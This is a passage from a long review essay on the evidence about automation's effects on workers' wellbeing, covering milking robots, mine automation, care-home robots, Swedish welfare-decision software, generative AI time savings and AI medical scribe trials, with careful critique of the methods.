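In *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, Giuntella, König and Stella (2025) followed people in the German panel from 2000 to 2020 and compared changes over time in occupations more and less exposed to AI. On average, they found no significant harm to wellbeing or mental health. Self-rated health improved slightly, mainly among workers without a degree. When they used workers' own reports of exposure to AI instead, they found small negative effects on life and job satisfaction. Vasiakina and Dudel describe a similar result from the paper's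 2023 version, in which self-reported exposure was associated with lower life satisfaction but not with worse mental health, anxiety or depression.

An occupational score counts people as exposed to AI even if their employer has never bought any, which makes real effects harder to find. Workers' own reports reflect actual use more closely, but people who are unhappy at work may be more likely to notice or mention a new system. If AI reduced satisfaction, the German data suggest the average reduction was small.

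That conclusion applies only to the AI in use at the time. The data end in 2020, two years before ChatGPT made generative AI widely available, so the study can't show how generative AI affects the people who now use it every day.

### What an industry average hides

An average effect can be small because everyone changes slightly or because a few people change a lot. If autonomy falls by 0.35 points on average across an industry, but only the one worker in ten who works with robots is affected, autonomy falls by 3.5 points for those workers, about a third of a standard deviation. The survey data of Nikolova and colleagues fit either possibility because the questionnaire did not ask who worked with a robot. Surveys that ask people about their own use of robots can distinguish the two, but they lose the advantage of the instrumental variable.

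Effects can also cancel out within a workplace. Nikolova and colleagues describe a study by Barrett, Oborn and colleagues (2012) of a hospital pharmacy that introduced a robot to dispense drugs. The pharmacists got medicines faster and had more time to advise patients. The assistants, who used to find and fetch the medicines, now mostly loaded packages where the robot indicated. The technicians gained status because the robot often jammed and only they were allowed to fix it, even when the assistants knew how. An average across the three groups could have shown no change in autonomy or competence.

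If the pharmacy's managers had let the assistants clear the jams, as the British factory did with its operators, the assistants might have gained skill and control from the same machine. National data would count one robot in either case. The data also leave out people who lost their jobs to robots, because the surveys of working conditions cover only people who are still employed.

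## Case studies of farms, mines and care homes

National robot counts miss nearly all the robots on farms. Norway's count of 14 industrial robots in farming, forestry and fishing, for example, leaves out milking robots. At the end of 2016, 1,726 Norwegian dairy farms had milking robots, according to Holte, Follo and colleagues in *Agriculture into the future*. International statistics class milking robots as service robots, so evidence about the people who work with them has to come from studies of farms.

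Milking robots have been on sale since 1992, and researchers have studied their users for more than two decades. The robots now make up 50–70% of newly installed milking systems in Germany, according to *Impact of Automation Level of Dairy Farms in Northern and Central Germany*.

### The milking day before and after

On a conventional farm, workers milk the cows two or three times a day at fixed hours, cleaning each cow's teats, attaching the milking cups and removing them. In New Zealand's grazing herds, milking takes up to a third of all labour. Mansouri (2021) notes in *Technology Adoption in New Zealand pastoral-based system* that milking often falls outside normal working hours, which makes workers hard to attract and keep.

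A milking robot uses feed to attract cows into a stall whenever they choose to come, and milks them without the farmer's help. The farmer now starts the day by checking the robot's reports. One of the Norwegian farmers Holte and colleagues interviewed spends five to ten minutes on this. Someone must also wash the robot several times a day, teach young cows to use it and fetch the cows that haven't come. Two studies cited in *Occupational Safety and Health with Technological Developments in Livestock Farms* found that 8.1% and 14.6% of cows were fetched each day, or about five and nine cows in a herd of 60.

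*The Social Robot* (Stræte, Vik and Hansen, 2017) draws on interviews at 26 farms in south-western Norway that use milking robots. The robots work around the clock and call the farmer's phone when they stop. One farmer said that "you have to bring the mobile with you to bed". Another could now come in at two in the afternoon, when the children got home from school, and help with homework. Flexibility was the most common reason for buying a robot, and nobody gave profit as a reason.

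The robot did not shorten the working day on these farms, because farmers kept more cows to pay for it and use its capacity. In the wider group of 36 farms that had built or renovated cowsheds, milk quotas (the amount a farm may sell) rose by 79% on average. Farmers with robots spent about as long in the cowshed as before and longer in the fields, because a larger herd needs more feed and produces more manure. To leave some slack, a few farmers kept 40 to 50 cows per robot instead of 60 to 70.

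### Lighter work, mixed effects on stress

The best-designed study of the change is a small Dutch one from 2003–2006. Van Dooren, Oude Vrielink and colleagues, in *Does automatic milking influence farmers health and wellbeing?*, studied 60 farmers in four equal groups. Two groups answered questionnaires at least three months before and six months after installing new equipment. One had bought a robot and the other a new milking parlour, where people still attach the cups. Lower scores mean fewer problems:

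| Problem | Robot, before | Robot, after | Parlour, before | Parlour, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strain on hands, arms, neck and shoulders (0–100) | 53 | 27 | 52 | 46 |
| Strain on lower back (0–100) | 54 | 36 | 50 | 43 |
| Working conditions, including flexibility (0–30) | 12.2 | 9.0 | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| Social life (0–30) | 19.3 | 17.6 | 13.6 | 12.0 |

Strain on the hands, arms, neck and shoulders fell by 26 points with a robot and by 6 with a new parlour, so the robot seems to account for about 20 points of the drop. Farmers who had used robots for more than two years had similarly low scores, which suggests that the relief lasts.

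These scores don't support Van Dooren and colleagues' other conclusion, that robots hinder farmers' social lives. The farmers who bought robots had more problems in their social lives before the robots arrived, and their scores improved about as much as the parlour group's. Farmers whose work already left them little time for other people may have been more likely to buy a robot.

A third group had bought robots and then gone back to conventional milking. They blamed poor technical performance, too many cows to fetch, and smaller gains in workload and flexibility than they had expected. Some had bought makes that nobody in the other groups used, so their experience may have little bearing on current robots. Most other surveys reach only farmers who still have a robot, so they miss the farmers it suited least.

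Karttunen, Rautiainen and Lunner-Kolstrup (2016), in *Occupational Health and Safety of Finnish Dairy Farmers Using Automatic Milking Systems*, surveyed 228 owner-operators who had also milked conventionally. Almost all of them (98.2%) said milking robots had reduced physical strain. On mental stress, 47.8% reported a decrease, 31.6% an increase and 19.7% no difference. Lundström and Lindblom (2021), in *Care in dairy farming with automatic milking systems*, surveyed 154 Swedish owners who knew both systems. More than 90% reported less physical strain, while roughly a third each reported more, less and unchanged mental stress.

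The Finnish answers help explain the split. Most farmers said that milking had become less monotonous, repetitive and hurried. But 51.7% found the constant standby stressful, and 71.5% found night alarms stressful, even though 87.3% had few or none in a month. The chance of an alarm therefore seems to trouble farmers more than the number of alarms, since a stopped robot leaves the whole herd unmilked until somebody restarts it. This fits the factory research on costly errors, in which responsibility could strain operators who had little to do.

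Standby duty is probably less wearing when people can share it. At one farm that Holte and colleagues visited, five partners took turns on a fixed schedule, so each had periods free of responsibility for the robot. A farmer who worked alone had to answer every alarm. One Swedish couple took their holidays in the United States, where the time difference meant that night alarms reached them in the evening. They solved many of the problems over the internet but still needed someone at home to handle the rest.

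In these surveys, people compare their current work with work they may have last done years ago. The Finnish farms had installed their robots five years earlier on average, and only a quarter of the farmers invited gave usable answers. Farmers who had installed a robot in the year of the survey were more likely than the others to say it had reduced their stress (71.4% against 45.5%). They may remember their old work better, have better robots or still be enjoying the novelty. If novelty explains the difference, a study that ends after six months will overstate the benefit.

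### The robot or the new cowshed

Farmers usually get a milking robot along with a new or renovated building, which could itself make the work more pleasant. Hansen and Stræte (2021), in *Dairy farmers' job satisfaction and the influence of automatic milking systems*, examined this with a survey of 1,288 Norwegian farmers, 739 of whom had robots. Robot owners were more satisfied with their working day, their safety and their work environment. Converted to Cohen's d, the differences are about 0.34 for the working day and the work environment, which is between small and medium, and only 0.12 for safety.

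The average cowshed dated from 2008 on robot farms and 1984 on the others. When Hansen and Stræte compared farms with cowsheds of similar age, robot owners were still more satisfied on all three questions. But in their model of job satisfaction across all the farms, which also included income and other factors, the age of the cowshed significantly predicted satisfaction, while having a robot did not. Another Norwegian survey, described by Holte and colleagues, found that the standard of the building explained satisfaction with safety and the work environment better than having a robot did.

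Much of the apparent effect on satisfaction may therefore come from the building. The physical relief is easier to attribute to the robot, because the Dutch farmers with new parlours also had new equipment but gained much less relief.

In the Norwegian survey, 60% of robot owners worked more than 2,500 hours a year, compared with 45% of the other respondents. Robot owners still reported a more flexible day and more time for family and friends. Choosing when to work may matter more to them than how many hours they work, but they also worked with other people more often, which could make it easier to get away from the farm. Robot owners with larger milk quotas were less satisfied than those with smaller ones, so expanding the herd to pay for the robot can reduce its benefit to the owner.

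### Two Canadian studies of mental health

The Canadian evidence on mental health is weaker. King, Matson and DeVries (2021), in *Connecting farmer mental health with cow health and welfare on dairy farms*, surveyed farmers in Ontario and analysed 28 farms, all with milking robots. They suggest that robot users may be slightly less stressed than Canadian farmers in general, because 27% of their 34 respondents had probable anxiety and 9% had probable depression, compared with 33% and 15% in a national survey. Each gap amounts to about two respondents.

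Comparisons within the Ontario group are more informative, though still tentative. Farmers who also had automated feeding scored 6.5 points lower on a 40-point stress scale than those who fed by hand or tractor, after the researchers adjusted for sex and for severe lameness in the herd. Only seven farms had automated feeding, and these may have been richer or better run. Farmers who did most of the work alone had higher anxiety and depression scores. Stress was also higher on farms where more cows were severely lame, but lameness could cause stress or result from a struggling farmer's neglect.

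For a University of Manitoba thesis, *Using quantitative methods to understand how dairy farmer wellbeing connects to farm management*, Tambadou (2024) surveyed 115 farmers in western Canada and Ontario. She compared 47 who had robots with 68 who did not and found no significant difference in stress, anxiety, depression, resilience or physical health. Groups of this size can reliably show only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so the survey would probably miss one as small as the Norwegian difference in satisfaction. The results make a large benefit to mental health unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

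Tambadou offers another possible explanation, that people tend to justify what they have bought. If owners of both systems do this, their answers will look alike even if one system is better. In Finland and Sweden, where researchers asked robot owners to compare the robot with their old system, the same habit would make the robot look better than it is. This habit can't easily explain the drop in physical strain among the Dutch farmers, who described their work before and after without having to say which system was better.

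### Owners and hired staff

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who chose the robot, own it and keep any profit from it. They also decide how many cows to keep and when to leave the cowshed. A hired milker controls none of this and may lose the job to the robot. For employees who stay, the robot should reduce shoulder strain as much as it does for owners, but their hours will be flexible only if their employer lets them choose when to work.

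Hired workers are common on these farms, so their absence from the research is a serious gap. In the Swedish survey, 83% of the farms had at least one employee, but Lundström and Lindblom report only the owners' answers, leaving out 86 other respondents, some of whom were presumably employees. Nearly half the Finnish farms had hired dairy workers, and most owners thought the robot had improved those workers' chances of staying healthy and uninjured. The owners' answers are useful evidence about the physical work, but owners are poorly placed to judge whether employees enjoy it.

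Interviews show more clearly how responsibility is divided. A Swedish farmer said that employees on robot farms need far more basic knowledge than people who stand in a milking pit, because they have to make their own decisions. Lundström and Lindblom describe this as a change from milker to stockperson, someone who watches the animals and acts on what they see. Yet owners found it hard to hand over responsibility for the alarms, since employees work in the daytime. In Finland, 67.6% of owners found it stressful to trust hired or relief workers with the robot.

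Some owners don't let employees use the robot. One Norwegian couple told Holte and colleagues that they could easily have taught a man who had worked for them for ten years to use it, if they had wanted to. They thought that using it properly took daily practice. Another farmer only switched the robot's menus to Estonian for his foreign staff and otherwise trusted their agricultural training. The couple's employee keeps the manual chores while the couple do the more skilled work. The foreign staff get responsibility for the robot but perhaps too little preparation. Poorly trained workers may also get hurt. One farmer was squeezed between a cow and the robot while trying to stop the cow from entering it.

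The few findings on hired workers are mostly favourable, but they come largely from employers. One study in the review of livestock farms reported positive outcomes for both family and non-family labour. In *Farmers' Perceptions on Implementing Automatic Milking Systems in Large USA Dairies*, farmers with at least seven milking stalls reported better working conditions. They also gave lower labour costs as a main reason for buying robots, and any workers who lost their jobs would not have benefited from the better conditions.

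Rotz and colleagues found that dairy farmers who adopted robots hired more skilled workers, who stayed longer. *Social and ethical implications of data and technology use on farms* contrasts this with accounts from Swedish farmers, who said that technology for calves and pigs could make work more standardised and let farms use cheaper, less skilled staff. The longer stays are a good sign about the new jobs, but they don't show that the original milkers became happier, because the farms may have replaced them.

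Tambadou's survey offers some indirect evidence about people with less say in farm decisions. Farmers who were not the main decision-maker scored lower on resilience than those who were, but had similar levels of stress, anxiety and depression. Many were probably relatives rather than employees, and the difference was not specific to robots. A better study would question owners and employees on the same farms before and after a robot arrived, and trace the employees who left.

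### Remote control and driverless trucks in mines

Mining shows how automation affects employees, since the mining company, not the operator, decides to buy the machine. In *From Grounded Skills to Sky Qualifications* (2006), Lena Abrahamsson and Jan Johansson studied an underground iron-ore mine in northern Sweden. Operators who once drove loading machines underground now steered them from a control room high in an office building. The work became cleaner, quieter and safer, but it made less use of the miners' older skills, such as judging the rock by sight and sound. Some also found it hard to reconcile an office-like job with their idea of what a miner was.

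A remote operator also can't climb out to clear a fault and has to wait for someone underground to do it. This resembles specialist control in the British factory, where operators waited for an engineer. Whether the wait is frustrating or restful presumably depends on who is held responsible for the lost ore.

Software does all the driving in driverless trucks. Controllers assign and supervise the trucks, sometimes from a distant city, while crews at the mine restart those that stop. Other employees still drive graders, water carts and service vehicles on the same roads. In 2014, a driverless truck and a water cart with a driver collided at a mine in Western Australia. In its report, the state regulator cited weaknesses in how the mine planned and assigned roads in the control system, and the water-cart driver's limited awareness of the truck's intended path. Part of the responsibility that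 a truck driver used to carry had moved to the people who maintained the digital map. The water-cart driver had to anticipate the truck's movements without being able to signal to a driver.

Neither the Swedish study nor the accident report measured satisfaction, strain or turnover before and after automation. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because automation often changes where people work as well as what they do. A driver who used to fly to a desert mine for weeks at a time may become a controller who goes home every evening. That could improve family life even if the work is duller. But a driver who can't move to the city may lose their job.

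### Robots in care homes

Care homes are short of staff and the work involves a lot of heavy lifting, so employers have reasons to buy robots other than cutting jobs. Japan has gone furthest in subsidising these robots, which include lifting aids, walking aids and sensors that alert staff when a resident tries to get out of bed.

Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka (2021), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, compared Japanese nursing homes with and without robots. Homes that adopt robots may be better managed to begin with, so the researchers used regional differences in subsidies as an instrumental variable. They found that robots led homes to employ more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and made staff easier to retain. The monthly pay of regular nurses fell, which the researchers considered consistent with a lighter burden of care.

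The fall in pay makes it harder to judge whether employees benefited. A nurse who works fewer night shifts for less money may be pleased or may miss the income, and the study didn't collect nurses' views on this. It also measured retention by care homes' own reports of difficulty keeping staff. Robot subsidies are a valid instrument only if the regions with generous subsidies weren't also helping care homes recruit in other ways.

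The same three researchers later followed homes over time in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024). Robot adoption was again associated with higher employment and better retention, especially where homes used monitoring robots. Care workers shifted effort towards tasks that need human contact, and homes used physical restraints less and had fewer residents with pressure sores. These are associations, but they suggest that robots could help to keep staff by taking over some of the checking, so that care workers can spend the time with residents.

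Like a milking robot, the sensor sends alarms at night, but the care worker who answers them is already at work and can hand over the duty when the shift ends. This may be one reason why alarms that trouble a farmer at home could relieve a care worker who would otherwise have to walk from room to room. Frequent false alarms would remove this advantage.

Other robots added work for staff. For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright observed a Japanese care home as it tried out a lifting machine, a humanoid robot that led exercises and a robotic seal meant to comfort residents. Staff soon stopped using the lifting machine because wheeling it between rooms took too long. A care worker had to stand beside the humanoid and encourage residents to join in. Staff had to watch the seal too, because one resident kept trying to pull off its fur and another became so attached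 that she would not go to bed without it. They also had to clean, charge, move and store the machines.

Wright studied one home over a short trial, and staff might have become quicker with practice. The national studies cover many more homes but can't show what happened on a particular ward. The type of robot probably explains much of the difference in their findings. A bed sensor works without a care worker present, whereas each machine in Wright's study needed a worker beside it.

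## Surveys and interviews in offices, services and public agencies

The software that helps Swedish towns decide on social assistance does its share of the work without an employee beside it, so it is more like a bed sensor than a lifting machine. Its effect on caseworkers therefore depends on how their employer uses the time it saves. The interviews in Trelleborg could describe how one town used that time, while a national survey can show whether caseworkers who have such software generally describe better or worse jobs than those who don't.

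### Swedish social workers with and without the software

Tafvelin, Forsgren and Stenling (2026), in *How is automation related to work characteristics and employee well-being?*, invited all 17,793 municipal social workers in Sweden to answer a questionnaire, and 6,882 did. They compared 345 respondents who worked with automated decision support with 1,083 who worked without it. All 1,428 worked in financial aid, where automation is most common and people do similar work.

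Both groups rated their jobs from 1 to 5, their vigour (how energetic they feel at work) from 0 to 6 and their burnout from 0 to 5:

| | Without software | With software | Cohen's d | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client contact | 4.01 | 3.89 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Role conflict | 2.91 | 3.02 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | 4.09 | 4.01 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Workload | 2.95 | 3.06 | 0.13 | Yes |
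| Autonomy | 4.22 | 4.19 | 0.06 | No |
| Role clarity | 4.23 | 4.21 | 0.04 | No |
| Skill variety | 4.46 | 4.45 | 0.01 | No |
| Burnout | 2.78 | 2.83 | 0.07 | No |
| Vigour | 4.25 | 4.22 | 0.03 | No |

Social workers with the software had less contact with clients, less support at work, a heavier workload and more role conflict (incompatible demands), though these differences were small.

Client contact was lower with automation, although its supporters expect it to give caseworkers more time for clients. The two groups reported almost the same autonomy, and given the size of the sample, a loss larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation is unlikely. This contradicts critics' expectation that automation takes away discretion. Trelleborg's division of work could explain both results, since the caseworkers who decide on applications there no longer meet the applicants.

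### Testing the Swedish result

A difference usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Nine independent comparisons therefore have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive if there are no real differences. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by nine, which gives about 0.6%. None of the four significant differences meets this stricter threshold. Client contact comes closest, at about 0.7%, while social support (3.3%) and workload (4.6%) are well above the threshold.

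The overall pattern is harder to dismiss. If the software made no difference, nine comparisons would produce about half a significant result by chance on average, and this survey found four. All nine differences, including the tiny ones, are also in the unfavourable direction. The nine results are not independent, because people with too much work also tend to report role conflict and burnout. Still, the two groups probably differ somewhat, even if the survey can't establish which of the four significant differences are real.

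It is much less certain that the software caused these differences. Swedish social services automate partly because demand is rising and staff are scarce, so a department may have bought the software because its caseworkers were already overloaded. Tafvelin and her colleagues surveyed each person only once and acknowledge that the groups may have differed in other ways. Respondents in the same municipality also share managers and caseloads, so 345 answers from a limited number of offices provide less information than 345 unrelated answers. Tafvelin and her colleagues describe no adjustment for this, so their results are probably less certain than the percentages above suggest.

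Another weakness could instead have made any real effect look smaller. The question covered automation in systems "at your workplace", so people who never used the software could have answered yes because their colleagues did. The sample description also wrongly counts 448 women in the group of 345. The percentages beside the counts imply groups of about 511 and 923, so it is unclear how the researchers divided the sample at each stage.

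Tafvelin and colleagues suggest that autonomy and varied work may have protected staff from burnout despite the heavier workload, but the results are also consistent with no such protection. Workload and burnout have a correlation of about 0.67 in the survey, so a workload difference of 0.13 standard deviations would normally go with a burnout difference of about 0.09, close to the observed 0.07. A survey of this size has less than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, so a non-significant result would be likely even if the extra work was slightly increasing burnout. A large effect is unlikely, however, because the plausible values for the burnout difference range only from about −0.05 to 0.19 standard deviations.

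Stenling, Tafvelin and Robert Lundmark also used the full sample of 6,882 for a companion paper on motivation. The financial aid workers are in both samples, so the two papers are not independent tests of how automation affects social workers.

### What managers promised

Interviews help explain how time-saving software could be associated with more work and less client contact. Svensson (2020), in *Automatisering*, interviewed managers, project leaders and caseworkers in several Swedish municipalities. Svensson found that automation could make social assistance more efficient and free resources for other uses, but also saw a serious risk that it would erode social work as a practice. The survey partly supports this concern. Client contact, which is central to social work, was lower with the software, but caseworkers' use of their skills was not.

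In the municipality where case officers wrote their tasks on sticky notes, plans for the saved time were vague. Andersson and colleagues followed the project for two years, mostly while staff and managers were still designing the automated process. The project manager assured staff that the aim was to free resources, not to lay people off, and argued that the municipality would need to recruit. Managers avoided the word "robot" because it could be "unsettling". They spoke of keeping "human warmth and contact" but never discussed how.

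In another Swedish study, *Balancing Optimism with Strategy*, Forsgren, Tafvelin and colleagues found that public-sector leaders supported their staff through automation by explaining its purpose and providing timely training, but were less often proactive. Such support can make a change easier to accept, but it doesn't determine who will meet the clients or how many cases each person will handle. If nobody decides this, staff can easily end up spending the saved time on the next application in the queue.

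### Robots and varied work in Finland

Finnish researchers have tested more directly whether the content of the remaining job matters. In 2018, Statistics Finland interviewed 4,110 employees for a long-running survey of working life, which included questions on robots for the first time. In *Job well robotized!*, Turja, Särkikoski and colleagues (2022) combined eight answers about satisfaction and meaning into a score out of 40. The 535 employees in workplaces with robots averaged 34.3 and everyone else 35.2, a difference of just under 0.2 standard deviations.

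Only 264 of the 535 worked with a robot themselves, and about 50 did so for most of their working time. For these 50, the score depended heavily on whether they found their work varied or monotonous. According to the published estimates, those who rated their work most monotonous scored about 4 points lower than people with equally monotonous work who didn't use robots. The gap roughly disappeared at the second most varied of the four ratings and reversed at the most varied. Variety made much less difference to the scores of people who spent less time with robots.

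Among 97 people who worked with robots for more than a quarter of their time, a quarter said the robots had freed them for more interesting tasks, and half said they had not. Those who said yes averaged 35.2, the same as employees in workplaces without robots, while those who said no averaged 31.6. If this difference reflects cause and effect, an employer who assigns someone to work with a robot should pay close attention to that person's other tasks.

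People who are unhappy at work may be quicker to call it monotonous, and one interview per person isn't enough to separate this from the effect of monotony itself. The estimates for heavy robot users are based on about 50 people, and most of the sample came from manufacturing. The finding could plausibly apply to offices and services, but these data don't establish that it does.

A second analysis of the same survey, *Basic human needs and robotization* (Turja, Särkikoski and colleagues, 2022), divided the data by field of work and examined the three needs in self-determination theory. Employees in workplaces with robots felt less competent (d of about 0.26), less connected to others (0.23) and less autonomous (0.15). They were slightly more satisfied with their pay and more likely to receive financial incentives, but these had little to do with their job satisfaction. Feeling competent was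 most closely linked to job satisfaction, although the measure of competence included finding the work meaningful and feeling valued, so some overlap with job satisfaction is inevitable.

Part of the gap in competence arises because the groups hold different kinds of jobs. Among industrial and construction workers, 31% had robots in their workplaces, compared with only 8% of healthcare workers, and industrial workers felt the least competent overall. Comparisons within a field avoid some of this problem. Office and retail staff and industrial workers were less satisfied in workplaces with robots. There was no significant difference in healthcare or in education, legal and social work, but those fields had only about 55 and 36 people in workplaces with robots, too few to detect a small difference.

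Healthcare also produced an exception, in which employees in jobs with little autonomy were more satisfied in workplaces with robots, while those in jobs with a lot of autonomy were less satisfied. Turja and colleagues suggest that robots weren't yet good enough to help people with broad responsibilities. The pattern was reversed in the hospital pharmacy described earlier, where pharmacists gained from the robot and assistants lost. The Finnish exception comes from follow-up tests after the main analysis, with perhaps 25 or 30 people in each group, so it needs confirming before hospitals base plans on it.

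In offices and shops without robots, 12.4% of employees felt that technology threatened to put them out of work, compared with 4.6% in other fields without robots. Office staff may become anxious about automation before it arrives, and a study that starts at installation would miss the start of that anxiety.

### Robots that come between colleagues

Schweizer, González-Romá and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Robots and Eudaimonic Well-being at Work*, asked how often people interacted with robots, not just whether their workplace had any. Their 299 respondents worked on the production lines of a company that cleans and repairs reusable supermarket containers, where robots lift and stack the packages. Those who interacted with robots more often reported slightly more autonomy, and respondents with more autonomy tended to report higher engagement and a greater sense of personal growth.

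The link to autonomy was very weak, as contact with robots accounted for less than 1% of the differences. The test was also one-sided, which makes it easier to call a result in the expected direction significant. There was no detectable link among employees with a negative attitude to robots. The company may also have given jobs near the robots to people who already had more freedom. Even so, the result counts against the idea that working closely with a robot must reduce autonomy, and it matches the experience of the British factory operators who took charge of their machines.

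For *Unintended Impacts of Collaborative Robots on Social Relations at Work*, Öborn, Palm and colleagues interviewed 21 people at a Swedish mechanical workshop, a university laboratory and the restaurants of an amusement park. All three workplaces had introduced robots to reduce physical strain, and the robots generally did so. At first the robots also gave people something to talk about, particularly in the laboratory, where curious staff from different departments started talking to one another.

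This effect faded as the robots became routine. In the restaurants, robots carried food from the kitchen and dirty dishes back, so waiting staff had fewer reasons to go there. One employee missed the conversations with kitchen colleagues and described standing in the café for almost ten hours a day with no chance to leave. The robots were also least useful when the restaurant was crowded and staff needed them most, because they got stuck and sometimes the food reached guests cold.

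In the laboratory, the robot opened and sorted samples, which gave staff a little time to help colleagues and, as one put it, "breathe and talk". But the number of samples kept growing, so another employee noticed no extra time. A manager said that staff could choose whether to use the robot, but that anyone who complained about their workload would be told to use it. In terms of self-determination theory, this choice gave staff little autonomy.

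These interviews can't show how common each experience is, and the robot did not cause the growth in samples. They do suggest a reason for the lower social support in the Swedish survey that is unrelated to stress or bad management. People get support from colleagues partly because work brings them together, and automation can remove the errands that create this contact.

### Time saved with generative AI

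Employees can often start using generative AI themselves, unlike the welfare software and the robots. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Just over half had used generative AI for work, and 37.4% had done so in the previous week. These recent users said it had cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Roughly half of them reported little or no change, and a few said they needed more time.

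Respondents also estimated their output, taking their output before using AI as 100. The correlation between time saved and extra output was 0.008, effectively zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the saved time as leisure during the working day. Leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of their time at work.

Workers who saved more time reported a bigger improvement in job satisfaction, even after Suh and Oh adjusted for changes in output. On a scale from −5 to +5, each 1% of working time saved was associated with an extra 0.039 points, or about 0.15 points for the average saving of 3.8% and about 0.4 for a saving of 10%. A 10% increase in output was associated with only 0.07 points. An employer who converts all the saved time into extra output might therefore lose most of the gain in satisfaction.

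All of these figures are workers' own estimates of AI's effects. People who like the technology may overstate both the time it saves and how much happier it makes them, which would create a link between the two. Workers' estimates of output are also likely to be inaccurate. Random errors in estimates of time saved or output push the correlation between them towards zero, so the near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it seems that saved time produces no extra output.

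Workers who hand a favourite task to AI may save time but enjoy the job less, so Suh and Oh asked which tasks people found fulfilling. The share of time spent on fulfilling tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others. Relatively few workers were clearly better off in both the time they saved and the tasks they were left with.

### When AI adds work

Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months observing work at an American technology company that gave its 200 employees broad access to generative AI. She and Aruna Ranganathan, a Berkeley professor, also drew on more than 40 interviews. Ye told Counts, a writer for the university's business school, that AI intensified work in three ways.

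Employees using AI did more work in three ways, often without being asked. First, they took on tasks that someone else would previously have done or that nobody would have attempted. Second, they worked during breaks, because sending a prompt over lunch or in the evening took so little effort. Third, they worked on several things at once, running AI in the background while they reviewed code, wrote documents or sat in meetings.

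Some employees ran several AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little help. Supervising agents is a form of monitoring, but it is very different from the uneventful screen-watching that worried Bainbridge. A train driver at grade 2 may have nothing to do for an hour, while someone running four agents may have to check one result, correct another and answer a colleague's question while trying to write something of their own. The risk in that job is overload and constant switching between tasks, although someone whose agents rarely need help could still get bored.

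Ye was most surprised by how differently employees could describe the same work. While they were prompting and experimenting, they spoke of momentum and new abilities. When they looked back over their work as a whole, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. A survey might therefore get a more positive answer by asking how people feel about using AI than by asking about exhaustion at the end of the month.

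The Korean and American findings may both be right. Suh and Oh asked workers to choose their main tasks and say how AI had changed the time each one took. If someone saved two hours a week on those tasks but spent three on work a colleague used to do, the survey could record a two-hour saving even though the person's week had grown by an hour. Incentives may also differ, since a Korean office worker with a fixed amount to produce can rest after finishing it, while an employee at a small technology company may gain status by taking on more.

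Ye and Ranganathan's study, which is still in progress, covers one company and has no comparison group, so a busy period or the company's ambitions may explain some of the intensification. Ye warned that heavy switching and less rest could lead to errors, and that managers may come to expect the extra effort, but she did not measure either outcome. Employees chose the extra work, but it could still harm them, since a heavy workload can cause strain even when people have control over it.

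### Who uses AI in the first place

Comparing AI users with non-users can mislead because the two groups had different jobs to begin with. Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*, surveyed 2,257 employees of one organisation about several of the job features in Hackman and Oldham's model. Employees whose jobs required more varied skills or gave them more autonomy were more likely to use AI. If half the employees at one level of skill variety use AI, the study's statistical model predicts that about 58% of those one unit higher will. For autonomy, the figure is 55%.

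Such a pattern is plausible because jobs with varied tasks offer more occasions to try an AI tool, and workers with discretion can try one without asking permission. But people in these jobs also tend to be more satisfied and motivated, so AI users could be happier than their colleagues even if AI had no effect on them.

To illustrate how large this bias could be, suppose AI users have 0.3 standard deviations more autonomy than non-users, and the correlation between autonomy and job satisfaction is 0.4. Users would be about 0.12 standard deviations more satisfied (0.3 × 0.4) even if AI had no effect. That is nearly as large as the workload difference among the Swedish social workers.

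Similar caution applies to the Korean survey, where more motivated workers were more likely to adopt generative AI, as were younger and better-educated workers. If users are more motivated than non-users, they may have been more motivated before they adopted the technology.

Reich and colleagues also surveyed people only once, so AI might have made some jobs more varied. They studied a single employer, and their eight measures of job design and perceived threat together explained little about who used AI. Employees who had used AI for longer were more likely to say that it had increased their tasks and responsibilities. This fits Ye and Ranganathan's observations, but people with heavy workloads may have turned to AI earlier for relief.

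Survey results can be biased in either direction by who chooses the technology. When employees decide whether to use AI, those with the best jobs may adopt it first, which makes AI look better for workers than it is. Employers may instead automate their most overloaded departments, which makes automation look more harmful than it is, as could have happened in Sweden. Employees rarely choose the software that schedules or monitors them, so the bias in surveys of algorithmic management comes mainly from employers' choices.

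Adjusting for autonomy and skill variety after the fact is only a partial fix, because AI itself may change these features of a job. The adjustment would then remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure. To avoid this, they have to measure people's jobs before the technology arrives or assign it at random.

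## Field trials of AI in clinics and offices

Researchers have randomly assigned AI tools in several field trials in real workplaces. Some of the most detailed trials on wellbeing test AI scribes, which listen to a medical appointment and draft the doctor's notes.

### From writing notes to checking them

Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, cite research in which doctors spent more than half their working day on electronic records and a quarter of it face to face with patients. An AI scribe takes over part of the record-keeping. With the patient's permission, the doctor records the conversation and receives a draft note straight afterwards. She can highlight any passage to hear the matching part of the recording, and she corrects the draft before filing it. She is still responsible for the note's accuracy,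 but she now checks the note instead of writing it.

Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, report a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Chance assigned 238 outpatient doctors from 14 specialties to one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of working. The trial lasted two months, and doctors used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%. The table compares each scribe group with the doctors who had no scribe. The brackets give the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data:

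| Outcome | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time writing notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Burnout, stress and work environment (10–50, higher is better) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |
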